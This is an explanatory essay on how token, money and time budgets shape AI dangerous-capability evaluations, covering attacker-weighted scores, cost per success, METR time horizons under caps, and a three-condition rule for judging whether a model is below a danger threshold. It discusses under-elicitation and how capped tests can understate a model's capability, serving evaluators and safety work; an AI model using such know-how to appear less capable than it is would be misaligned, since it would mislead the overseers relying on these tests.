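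The cap itself may be uncertain. Someone planning delivery routes may not know exactly when the drivers have to leave, for example. Graham and colleagues describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution K over caps, and the score is

score = E[u(t, cap)],

where the average is over both the algorithm's running times and the caps in K. If the user knows the cap and doesn't care about speed, the score is the share of problems solved, F(cap). If the user doesn't care about speed but the cap is uncertain, the score is the average of F(cap) over K. A solution found early then counts for more, because it is more likely to arrive before the cap.

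To see how much the choice of utility function matters, they rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition under several functions, and each produced a different top three. They also compared 972 settings of minisat on 20,118 instances under four utility functions. The best setting under one function achieved between 63% and nearly 100% of the highest possible score under another. Using the wrong function can therefore lead to a much worse choice of setting, although some pairs of functions are almost interchangeable.

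### Weighting success by attackers' budgets

For a dangerous capability evaluation, K can be the distribution of actors' budgets for an attack. An actor with budget b succeeds with probability F(b), and success early in the budget is no better than success near its end. The score is then the average of F(b) over K, which is the chance that a randomly chosen actor succeeds.

Suppose a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, a change AISI considers possible. The shares of actors in the table are invented.

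| Budget in tokens | Share of actors | Success rate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 60% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| 10 million | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| 50 million | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |

The actor-weighted score is 10.5%.

K is hard to choose because nobody has a census of attackers and their budgets. If a tenth of the attackers moved from the lowest budget to the highest, the score would be 13%. Falling prices also change K. If the price per token fell to a fifth of its current level, each group could buy five times as many tokens, and the score would rise to at least 21% with the same model. An evaluator should therefore publish the success rate at each budget as well as the average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

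When the user knows only the rough scale of the budget, Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions to what the user knows. If the user knows the smallest possible budget b<sub>0</sub> and the average logarithm of the budget, this is a Pareto distribution. The share of actors with a budget larger than b is then (b<sub>0</sub>/b)<sup>a</sup>, where a is a constant. With a = 1, doubling b halves this share.

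Each success then counts in proportion to the share of actors who could have paid for it. In the earlier ten-run example, six runs succeeded after 0.6, 1.5, 3, 7, 12 and 26 million tokens, and four failed. If b<sub>0</sub> is 1 million tokens and a is 1, the score is

(1 + 1/1.5 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/12 + 1/26) / 10 = 22.6%.

The plain success rate is 60%, but most of the later successes would be too expensive for most actors. Only 1 in 40 actors could afford more than the cap of 40 million tokens, so even if all four failures had been runs stopped at the cap, letting them continue could have added at most one point.

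For the same reason, capped runs are enough to estimate this kind of score, even when the average running time is infinite. Graham and colleagues proved that the computing time required depends on the utility function and the desired accuracy, not on the average running time. By their formula, about 670 independent runs guarantee an error below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the cap is high enough that only 5% of actors could exceed it. In the Pareto example, that cap is 20 million tokens.

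### When one success is enough

An actor-weighted average can be misleading for assessing danger because all the actors exist at once, and a single success may be enough to cause a disaster. In Graham and colleagues' setting, by contrast, a user faces one cap, drawn from K.

Suppose there are ten actors in the proportions above: six with the lowest budget, three with the middle one and one with the highest. If each attempts the same task once and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

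1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.85<sup>3</sup> × 0.70 = 68%.

The results probably are not independent, because all ten actors use the same model and a task too hard for one is often too hard for the others. At the other extreme, actors with larger budgets might succeed on every task that actors with smaller budgets do. At least one actor would then succeed on 30% of tasks, the success rate of the best-funded actor. Either figure is well above the average of 10.5%.

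The actor-weighted average can also rank two models in the wrong order. A model that succeeds 11% of the time at every budget has a higher average than the model in the table, but the best-funded actors would succeed almost three times as often with the model in the table. If a success by one of these actors would cause 100 times as much damage as a success by any other actor, they would account for 98% of the expected damage from that model. For such harms, the success rate at the largest plausible budget is more useful than the average.

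However, well-funded actors may be able to cause the harm without the model, in which case their success rate overstates how much the model adds. If evaluators can estimate each group's success rate without the model, they can subtract it from F(b) before weighting. Actors with small budgets may then matter more than they would if the raw success rates were used.

### Why speed matters less for danger

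People who use solvers often have good reasons to care about speed. Balyo and colleagues note that a larger program may call a solver thousands of times during a single execution, so a small saving on each call adds up. The 2016 competition had a separate track for such uses, with a timeout of 60 seconds.

An attacker who needs one working exploit gains little from finding it in ten minutes instead of ten hours. If A and B in the first example were AI agents, PAR-2 would rank A as more capable even though B solves ten more tasks. But B would be more dangerous if the attacker can spend 60 units on each task.

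Running time still matters because it affects who can carry out the attack. Suppose every actor has a budget of at least 10 units per task, but only a share q has a budget of at least 60. The actor-weighted score is 60% for A and 70% × q for B, so B scores higher only if more than about 86% of actors have the larger budget. Unlike the choice of k, an estimate of q is a claim about the world that people can investigate and dispute.

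Speed also matters when an attacker has to act before a deadline, such as the release of a security patch. If the evaluator knows only the average time until the patch, m, the maximum-entropy method gives an exponential distribution for that time, and a success at time t counts e<sup>−t/m</sup>. With an average of 10 days, an exploit found after one day counts 90%, and one found after 20 days counts 14%. Because t is clock time, the evaluator would need to record it separately from tokens.

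### Cost per success

Irregular's cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, can be used as a score as well as to choose a cap. It measures what an attack would cost rather than how often attacks work. The table shows 100 invented runs on difficult tasks, priced at one dollar per million tokens. Runs that don't succeed continue to the cap.

| Cap in tokens | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost per additional success |
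|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 million | 10 | $488 | $49 | $32 |
| 10 million | 25 | $893 | $36 | $27 |
| 20 million | 35 | $1,583 | $45 | $69 |
| 50 million | 40 | $3,443 | $86 | $372 |

The cost per success falls at first because a higher cap gives more runs time to finish. It starts to rise once an additional success costs more than the average so far, which happens beyond 10 million tokens in this example.

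An attacker can sometimes gain more by using a higher cap than the one with the lowest average cost per success. Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, makes one run at each, and gains $100 from every success. Raising the cap from 10 million to 20 million tokens costs $69 per additional success, so it is worthwhile even though the average cost rises. Raising it again to 50 million costs $372 per additional success, which is more than the attacker gains. An attacker who gains $1,000 per success would pay for the longer runs too. An evaluator who reports only the lowest cost per success would miss the last 15 of the 40 successes.

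Real results show the same rise. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench runs with a $0.80 cap and 86.4% with a $2.10 cap. The cost per successful run rose from $0.34 to $0.48, and each additional success cost about $1.53. The researchers report costs per solved task that are about three times the costs per successful run, because they divide the total cost of three runs per task by the average number of tasks solved in a single run.

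A model can have a low cost per success and still succeed rarely. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of its runs, and because a refusal costs almost nothing, it had the lowest cost per success in those tests, about $0.14. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate alongside the cost, and exclude refusals from both when they want to know what the model could do if it complied.

An average over many tasks can also hide how expensive the hard ones are. According to AISI, Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. If nine tasks cost $1 each to solve and a tenth costs $1,000, the average cost per success is about $101. A report is more informative if it groups tasks by difficulty and gives the cost for each group, along with the number of tasks that no run solved.

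The choice of scaffold can affect cost as much as the choice of model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with several scaffolds on ten tasks that involved finding security flaws. With OpenCode, the model solved all ten for $8.58, or $0.86 per success. With Cybench's own scaffold, it solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success, and with EnIGMA, it solved five for $21.06. Cybench's scaffold and EnIGMA both shorten the conversation by cutting off old text, which may force the agent to repeat work, but the experiment did not isolate the cause of the cost difference.

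Cost-saving methods do not help every scaffold. One method, PAgent, reduced the cost per success from $2.68 to $1.70 with OpenAI's Codex, but raised it from $4.21 to $7.74 with EnIGMA. An attacker can try several scaffolds and keep the cheapest, so a cost per success measured with only one may be far higher than the attacker would pay.

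## Compare models and track progress at matched budgets

Evaluators often compare models with each other or with their predecessors, but the comparison can be misleading if the models had different budgets, or if they shared a budget that was too small for the better model. Time horizons, a widely used measure of progress in AI agents, are a clear example because a budget cap rules out the longest tasks first.

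### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. For example, if three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

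METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log<sub>2</sub>(t).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and a larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, and at 80% the odds are 4. The two horizons are therefore

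H<sub>50</sub> = 2<sup>α/β</sup> and H<sub>80</sub> = H<sub>50</sub> × 2<sup>−ln(4)/β</sup>.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a β of about 0.7, so its odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles. Because the curve has only two parameters, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR points out that doing better on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve.

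METR limits both tokens and time in each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. Its published time horizons are therefore closer to estimates of what a model can do with an ample budget than to scores at one fixed budget.

### The latest figures

In the 2025 paper, frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide because the best models had solved most of the tasks, and few tasks were very long. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

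On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite that includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures apply to work that software can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

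The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people who gave up or failed. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed five-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than five hours.

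However, equal growth in a time horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

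### Why one cap removes the longest tasks first

ErnestScribbler varied the human times but not the agents' token budgets, which can also change the trend. In the UK AISI data described earlier, the tokens needed for a task grow with human time t to a power a between about 0.7 and 1. With k as a constant, the number of tokens needed is

n = k·t<sup>a</sup>.

With a cap of c tokens, the longest task an agent can reach is therefore

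t<sub>max</sub> = (c/k)<sup>1/a</sup>.

Multiplying the cap by m multiplies this ceiling by m<sup>1/a</sup>. For example, a cap 20 times as large makes the ceiling 20 times as high if a is 1, and about 72 times as high (20<sup>1/0.7</sup>) if a is 0.7. The table shows the ceilings for an agent that needs at least 1 million tokens for a one-hour task.

| Cap in tokens | Longest task, a = 1 | Longest task, a = 0.7 |
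|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 50 million | 50 hours | 267 hours |

With the smaller cap, this agent would fail every task that takes a person a full working day, while its results on 15-minute tasks would hardly change.

The true power is uncertain. Token caps cut off runs that would have succeeded with more tokens, mostly on long tasks, so the estimate may be too low. But short tasks have more successful runs, and the lowest token count among many successes tends to be lower than among a few, which pushes the estimate up. UK AISI also puts week-long work at billions of tokens, more than the fitted power implies. For example, if a one-hour task takes 5 million tokens and a is 1, a 40-hour task takes only 200 million.

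The observed change was smaller than the ceiling. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased UK AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, a factor of 7. One recent model's horizon rose by a factor of 6, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The gap is unsurprising because the ceiling comes from the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while an 80% horizon requires the agent to succeed 80% of the time. Agents also fail for reasons that more tokens cannot fix. If tokens were the only obstacle, a sevenfold increase would imply that the budget needed for 80% reliability grows as human time raised to a power of about 1.5.

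### How the cap changes the trend

A fixed cap can make progress look slower than it is. If the cap is 4 hours, a model that could otherwise manage 16-hour tasks will look little better than one that could manage 8-hour tasks. The cap understates the abilities of newer models the most because they are closer to it.

UK AISI had earlier estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If "steeper" means more doublings per year, and the low-cap trend for those models was also 4.7 months, the doubling time at the higher cap would be about 2.9 months, and horizons would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

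That calculation is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the 60% comparison. A trend fitted to one year of frontier models also depends on few models. But the calculation's result points in the same direction as the other evidence that newer models gain more from large budgets.

To estimate a horizon at each budget, UK AISI fitted a logistic curve to "token-censored" success rates, in which a success counts only if it came within the budget. It added a penalty on extreme parameter values, which keeps the fit stable when a model solves nearly all the tasks or almost none. The results can depend on such choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own penalty that had affected its measurements.

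The method also assumes that success falls smoothly with the logarithm of task length, but a cap can cause a sudden drop. If an agent solves 90% of tasks up to 4 hours long and none of the longer ones because it runs out of tokens, its true 80% horizon is 4 hours. The fitted curve smooths out the drop, so its estimate depends on how many tasks lie on each side of 4 hours.

High caps create a different problem, because fitting the curve reliably requires failures on long tasks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and a fit to short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model failed them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes.

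Raising the token cap turns some failures on long tasks into successes, which makes the estimated horizon longer but less certain. The longest cyber task takes an expert only about 12 hours, so UK AISI's 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. Measuring the trend at 50 million tokens requires longer tasks as well as longer runs.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A single score or horizon can rise because a model solves new tasks, solves familiar tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these changes on their five main benchmarks and the hacking tasks:

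- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them, where fewer is better.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, reach increased mainly on harder tasks.

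Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so a simple average could hide an improvement in efficiency. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the tasks that every model had solved at least twice. The overall pattern was the same.

Efficiency matters most under a tight cap, because a model that needs half as many tokens can finish tasks that would otherwise exceed the cap. With a generous cap, the score depends mainly on reach (how many tasks the model can solve) and reliability (how often it succeeds at them). Suppose an old model can solve 50 of 100 tasks and succeeds at those in 60% of runs, for a score of 30%. Its successor can solve 70 tasks with 80% reliability, for a score of 56%. Greater reach alone would have raised the score to 42%, and greater reliability alone to 40%.

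An increase in reach may matter most for dangerous capability evaluations, because it means the model can do something its predecessor could not. Greater reliability makes an existing ability easier to use, and greater efficiency means using it takes fewer resources. But UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### What to match

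McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. The right quantity to match depends on the question.

| What the evaluator matches | What the comparison shows | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which model does more with the same amount of text | Tokens differ in price and computation |
| Money | Which model does more for a given user's budget | Price changes can look like changes in ability |
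| Clock time | Which model does more before a deadline | Server speed and the number of agents running at once |
| Nothing, with each model run to its plateau | Which model can do more at any cost | One model may need far more money than the other |

In the first section's example, model A solved 55 tasks and model B solved 52 when each used 5 million tokens. If B's tokens cost a quarter as much, B could use 20 million for the same money and would solve 75 tasks to A's 55. A had almost stopped improving by 20 million tokens, so B would also lead if each model ran until its score levelled off.

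Equal token budgets are usually the best basis for tracking progress, since token counts don't depend on prices or server speed. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) uses cumulative input and output tokens partly because several agents working in parallel can use more computation than one agent in the same time.

Matching budgets by weighted token count is a compromise between matching them by raw tokens and by money. *Agent in a Bottle* counts each output token as two uncached input tokens and each cached input token as a tenth of one. A run with 20 million cached, 2 million uncached and 0.5 million output tokens therefore uses 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 million weighted tokens, although the raw total is 22.5 million. With fixed weights, later price changes don't affect old results, but the weighted count is proportional to actual cost only if the prices of the token types are in the same ratios as the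 weights.

Comparing models at one total budget may still be too narrow. *Infrathon* (2026) gave agents equal time on graphics processors to speed up AI infrastructure. On three tasks, the model that led halfway through was not the final winner, and on two tasks the leader was still different after three quarters of the time. When the same total was split into shorter runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on three of six tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six. To compare the best that each model can do, evaluators should therefore match the total budget and let each model use it in whichever way works best for that model.

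Running each model until its score plateaus is a good way to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do. The comparison fails if only one model has levelled off, because the other model's score is then just a lower bound. If the model that is still improving is already ahead, the evaluator can be fairly confident about which model is more capable, but not about the size of the gap.

### Whether longer horizons cost more

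METR's trend uses each model's best performance and does not hold spending constant. Some analysts therefore argue that longer horizons come partly from developers and users spending more on computation. They take the budget at which a model's horizon stops improving and divide it by the horizon, which gives a cost per hour of human work. This cost seems to rise with the horizon, and for some models it approaches or exceeds a software engineer's hourly pay.

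Others object that this overstates the cost. A 50% horizon depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those expensive runs too. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range required a budget of more than $10 per task. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person would, with no upward trend. Even if each run were capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon would still double about every three months.

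The lower figure is also biased, because it counts only successful runs, which tend to be cheaper, while a user also pays for failures. Including failures raises the cost for some models but does not produce an upward trend. Both calculations also rely on approximate prices.

In UK AISI's separate results, models' time horizons doubled every 4.7 months under a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, so much of the progress did not require more tokens per run. The price per token could still have risen. Horizons grew faster at 50 million tokens, so users who can pay for long runs have gained more. For a danger evaluation, whether an attacker can afford the run matters more than how its cost compares with human wages. A criminal group could easily pay $100, even if a person could do the same work for $80.

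### When older models are no longer available

After developers retire an old model, evaluators may have only its capped results. Suppose the old model solved 30% of tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and another 50% of its runs reached the cap. Its successor solves 45% with 2.5 million tokens and 70% with 50 million. Part of the 40-point gain from 30% to 70% could come from the larger budget.

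If the new agent did not know its limit, the evaluator can use its long runs to find the score at 2.5 million tokens, which gives a matched gain of 15 points. That comparison is fair but may miss most of the improvement. The gain at 50 million tokens could be anything from −10 to +40 points, because the old model would have solved between 30% and 80% if its capped runs had continued. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from these results how much of the difference is progress.

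Evaluators can avoid the problem by running each important model at a high cap while it is still available and recording the tokens used before each success. Otherwise, the record is likely to have gaps. By August 2026, METR had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as complete.

An evaluator can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and rerun it as a fixed reference whenever the tasks, scaffold or budget changes. If the reference model's score rises from 20% to 30% after such a change, the evaluator should not attribute a similar rise in a newer model to better capability, because the change itself can raise scores. This comparison is only rough, since a newer model may gain more than the reference model from the same increase in budget.

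## Judge whether a low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold

If a developer finds that a model is below a danger threshold, it can release the model without the extra safeguards the threshold requires. A low score supports that decision only if the model would also score low with the money and time that the attackers the developer has in mind could spend. An evaluator therefore has to know whose budget the threshold refers to, which published frameworks only partly specify.

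### What the frameworks ask for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets no token limit, time limit or number of attempts for capability tests. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety.

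Two of Anthropic's thresholds refer to resources. One concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of scarce world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. The other concerns automated AI research. One way for a model to reach it is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5".

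An evaluator can use such a description to set a token cap. Suppose a weapons programme with $5 million spends $1 million on running a model and divides the work into 100 tasks. It can spend $10,000 per task, which buys 10 billion tokens at one dollar per million. That is 200 times the cap of 50 million tokens in AISI's hacking tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific. It included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. The current version of the policy mentions that requirement only in its change history.

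Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, but it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team was more precise in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the under-elicitation was significant but the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests were unlikely to show them crossing.

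That argument works only while the margin is large. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but said that such judgments were becoming harder to make with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes this passage and objects that such tests are not meant to provide a lower bound. The objection is fair, because a lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot show that it is below one.

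OpenAI's definition of "critical" cyber capability doesn't mention a budget either. Under this definition, a model can reach the critical level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. Such a model would qualify whether it needed a million or a billion tokens per exploit.

Some laws use a different measure, the computation that went into training a model. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the Act, depends on such legal compute thresholds. These thresholds don't count inference, the computation used to run the model after training.

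More inference can partly make up for less training. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is below the EU threshold, but with ten times the inference it might perform like a model above the threshold, trained with 1.5 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability test with a low cap on inference would also miss this improvement.

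*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a similar exchange rate in benchmark data. On difficult science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as many operations reached with 111,000. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, although these two token counts differ only 14-fold. The rate also varies between tasks. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, but on another benchmark the smaller one gained more.

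### A decision rule with three conditions

An evaluator can reasonably conclude that a model is below a threshold if three conditions hold:

1. The cap is at least as large as the budget of the actor in question.
2. The share of runs that succeeded plus the share that reached the cap is below the threshold, even after allowing for sampling error.
3. The success curve is flat at the cap.

This rule needs a numerical threshold. Frameworks describe thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which score on a particular set of tasks would correspond to the danger. Suppose that score is 20%, and two models each attempt a set of tasks once.

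| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 12% | 12% |
| Stopped by the cap | 3% | 40% |
| Highest possible score if the capped runs had continued | 15% | 52% |
| Second condition, before sampling error | Met | Not met |

Both models have the same score, but model C would have stayed below 20% even if every capped run had gone on to succeed. Model D would have exceeded 20% if one in five of its capped runs had succeeded, so its result is inconclusive.

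Sampling error can change the verdict on model C. If each run uses a different task and the tasks are a random sample, the upper 95% confidence limit on model C's 15% score depends on the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | Just under 20% |
| 500 | 18% |

Model C fails the second condition with 100 tasks, because its low score could be due to chance, and barely passes with 200. If each task is run several times, the evaluator has to resample whole tasks rather than individual runs to find the confidence limit.

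The second condition protects against underestimating attackers' budgets, which nobody knows precisely. Model C's limit of 15% holds however long the same runs continue. The condition would be stricter than necessary if an actor's budget were known to be exactly 50 million tokens, the same as the cap, because a run that reached the cap would then be a failure for that actor too.

The third condition is needed because the 15% limit counts runs that ended by themselves as failures. If many successes come just before the cap, long attempts are working, and some agents that gave up early might have succeeded with a scaffold that made them continue.

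A curve does not have to be perfectly flat to meet this condition. If one of 200 runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, the score is rising by half a percentage point per doubling. At that rate, model C would need 16 more doublings, or about 65,000 times the budget, to go from 12% to 20%. If the score had risen by 4 points in the last doubling, two more doublings at the same rate would be enough.

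For model D, the evaluator can extend some of the capped runs. On 200 tasks, 24 runs succeeded and 80 reached the cap. Suppose the evaluator resumes a random 40 of the 80 with five times the original cap, and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, at most 4 of the 80 would have succeeded within the higher cap, so the score would be at most 28 of 200, or 14%.

Model D still doesn't meet the second condition if those runs continue to the new cap. An agent that never stops before solving a task will always have many capped runs, so it can never meet this condition. In that case the evaluator can make the narrower claim that the model is below 20% for actors with up to five times the original budget, and make no claim about larger budgets. The 14% also has to stay below 20% after an allowance for luck in the choice of tasks.

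A developer with an inconclusive result can test further, or add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did both with its Astra model. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capability. It slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had assumed from the inconclusive result that Astra was below the threshold, it would have developed the model for those weeks without the safeguards the model turned out to need.

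### Other scaffolds and more attempts

Even a model that meets all three conditions has passed only for the scaffold and number of attempts tested. Model C solved 12% of tasks with one run per task. An attacker with ten independent runs per task could solve from 12% to 72%, depending on how much results vary between runs of the same task.

The first condition therefore applies to the actor's total budget for a task. An actor with 500 million tokens can use them in one run or in ten runs of 50 million each, so the evaluator has to check both.

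Changing the scaffold can matter as much. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* found that a different scaffold doubled the number of security tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved. Testing several scaffolds helps, but attackers can also use ones that didn't exist at the time of the test.

### Why a result ages

A fall in prices can undo the first condition without any change in the model. Suppose a cap of 50 million tokens costs $50 and the actor can spend $10 per task, so the cap is five times the actor's budget. If the price per token falls by a factor of r each year, the actor will be able to afford more than the cap after

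ln(5) / ln(r) years.

This is about 18 months if prices fall threefold each year and about 8 months if they fall tenfold. A scaffold that needs half as many tokens for the same success shortens the time further because it halves the attacker's cost.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability has fallen much faster than that. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 per year. The estimate is rough, since a weighted average gave 27-fold without one extreme case and 32,000-fold with it. These figures are based on the cheapest model that reaches each score, so they include the arrival of new models and don't measure how fast the price of any one model falls. They are better evidence of how quickly a capability spreads to people with less money.

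A developer can evaluate each new model before release. Old models with downloadable weights are harder to deal with, because people can keep running them with better scaffolds and on cheaper hardware, and the developer cannot take them back.

Ord points out that inference also changes who has access to a capability, since users who can pay more get better performance from the same model. This matters most for actors who need only a few results. Running a model with 100 times the usual inference would be too expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a group seeking information for one weapon could pay for it on a handful of tasks. More models are therefore dangerous when such a group uses them.

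A token cap that was high enough for older models can be too low for newer ones. On most of the benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla examined, newer models kept improving up to larger token counts than older ones did.

Evaluators should therefore give each result an expiry date, based on the gap between the cap and the actor's budget and on how quickly prices are falling. They should also repeat the test when a much better scaffold appears. Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and could recheck old results each time. Its policy also requires updates between reports when it deploys a significantly more capable model, but not when an existing model becomes cheaper to run.

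### Objections to high-budget tests

Testing at an attacker's full budget can be very expensive. Five runs at each of 71 tasks, with the weapons programme's 10 billion tokens per run, could cost up to $3.55 million at one dollar per million tokens. Few government institutes could pay that for every new model. A large developer with a hypothetical training budget of $500 million could, since each evaluation would cost less than 1% of that budget. An evaluator can also spend much less by testing a random sample. Twenty runs of the same length would cost at most $200,000, but they would give only a rough estimate.

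Long runs can also take weeks. If each turn processes 100,000 tokens and takes 30 seconds, a run of 50 million tokens takes about four hours, and a run of 10 billion takes about 35 days. Running tasks in parallel does not shorten a run, because each run is a single sequence of turns. Splitting the work among several agents can shorten it, but the test then measures a team of agents rather than a single one.

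Developers have accepted delays and large compute overheads for safety reasons before. OpenAI slowed Astra, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. None of these examples involved waiting for long evaluation runs, so they show only that delays and compute overheads are not automatically unacceptable.

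Testing less often may be a better way to save time than testing with less compute. Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. OpenAI's framework combines automated tests that need few resources with less frequent, more rigorous tests. A developer that cannot wait for the rigorous tests can release the model with the safeguards for the higher level.

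In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against compute and updating developers' preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". Limiting tests to realistic use reduces their cost, because evaluators need not test budgets that no plausible attacker has. The curve also helps evaluators decide where to pay for long runs. If the score levelled off at a hundredth of the budget while most runs that had not solved their task were still going, a few long runs are enough as a check.

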